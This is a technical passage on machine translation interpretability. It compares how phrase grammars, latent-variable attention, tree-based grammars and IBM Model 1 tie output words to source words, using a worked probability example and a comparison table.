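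The displayed alignment may also not be the main source of the output. The number of phrases follows a fixed distribution, $p(n) = \lambda(1-\lambda)^{n-1}$, with $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.9, so a single segment has a prior probability of at least 0.5 for every sentence. The phrase model then sums the probabilities of the derivations over all values of $n$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7, and a translation has a probability of 0.02 in one piece and 0.05 in three phrases. The one-piece derivation contributes $0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.014$, and the three-phrase derivations contribute $0.063 \times 0.05 \approx 0.003$. Ignoring other values of $n$, over 80% of the probability comes from a derivation that aligns the whole source sentence to the whole translation. When Wang and colleagues display an alignment, they show the best derivation with exactly three phrases. It would help to report how much of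 the output's probability comes from three-phrase derivations.

In one example, the model first translated a German sentence as "The euro crisis closes the loop". When a rule required it to translate the last three German words as "is coming full circle", it produced "The European crisis is coming full circle". The rule did not cover "euro", yet that word changed too. Perhaps the model had not treated the beginning of the sentence as a separate phrase in the original translation, and the new rule forced it to.

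### What a tree adds

Comparing the models by what can influence a target word or phrase, once its alignment is fixed, gives a different picture from comparing them by the kind of link they have:

| Model | Discrete link | Tree | Excludes source words outside the link | Excludes target words elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | no | no | no | no |
| Latent-variable attention | yes | no | no | no |
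| Operation sequence | yes | implied | no | no |
| Phrase grammar | yes | yes | no | yes, in other phrases |
| Kim's grammar, contextual encoding | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Kim's grammar, no contextual encoding | yes | yes | yes, with the restrictions on links and rules | yes |
| IBM Model 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |

IBM Model 1, in the last row, is a statistical translation model from 1993. Wu and colleagues show that their latent-variable attention is a neural generalisation of it. In Model 1, the probability of a target word depends only on the source word it aligns to. Its word links are therefore guaranteed as strongly as those in the strictest version of Kim's grammar, though it uses no tree. The same restriction means that "black" produces "noir" and "noire" in the same proportions after every noun, so the model can't make the adjective agree with the noun.

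A tree restores some context without making every prediction depend on the whole sentence. In Kim's grammar, a rule higher in the tree can supply the gender of "noir", and the derivation records which rule that was and which source words it could have used.

The tree also links units larger than a word. For "jump twice after walk", latent-variable attention could align WALK to "walk" and each JUMP to "jump". These links would be correct, but they would not explain why there are two JUMPs. "Twice" would have affected whether the decoder aligned to "jump" again, which the alignment cannot record. Kim's grammar links JUMP JUMP, as a unit, to "jump twice".

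A tree records the order in which the model combined the parts. The two derivations of WALK JUMP JUMP have the same word links, so a word alignment can't distinguish them. The phrase grammar can, but only where they differ in how they combine whole phrases. If it split the input into "jump twice" and "after walk", it could swap the two phrases and translate each in turn. The tree would then explain the order of the output but not the repetition of JUMP, which the neural network would produce internally.
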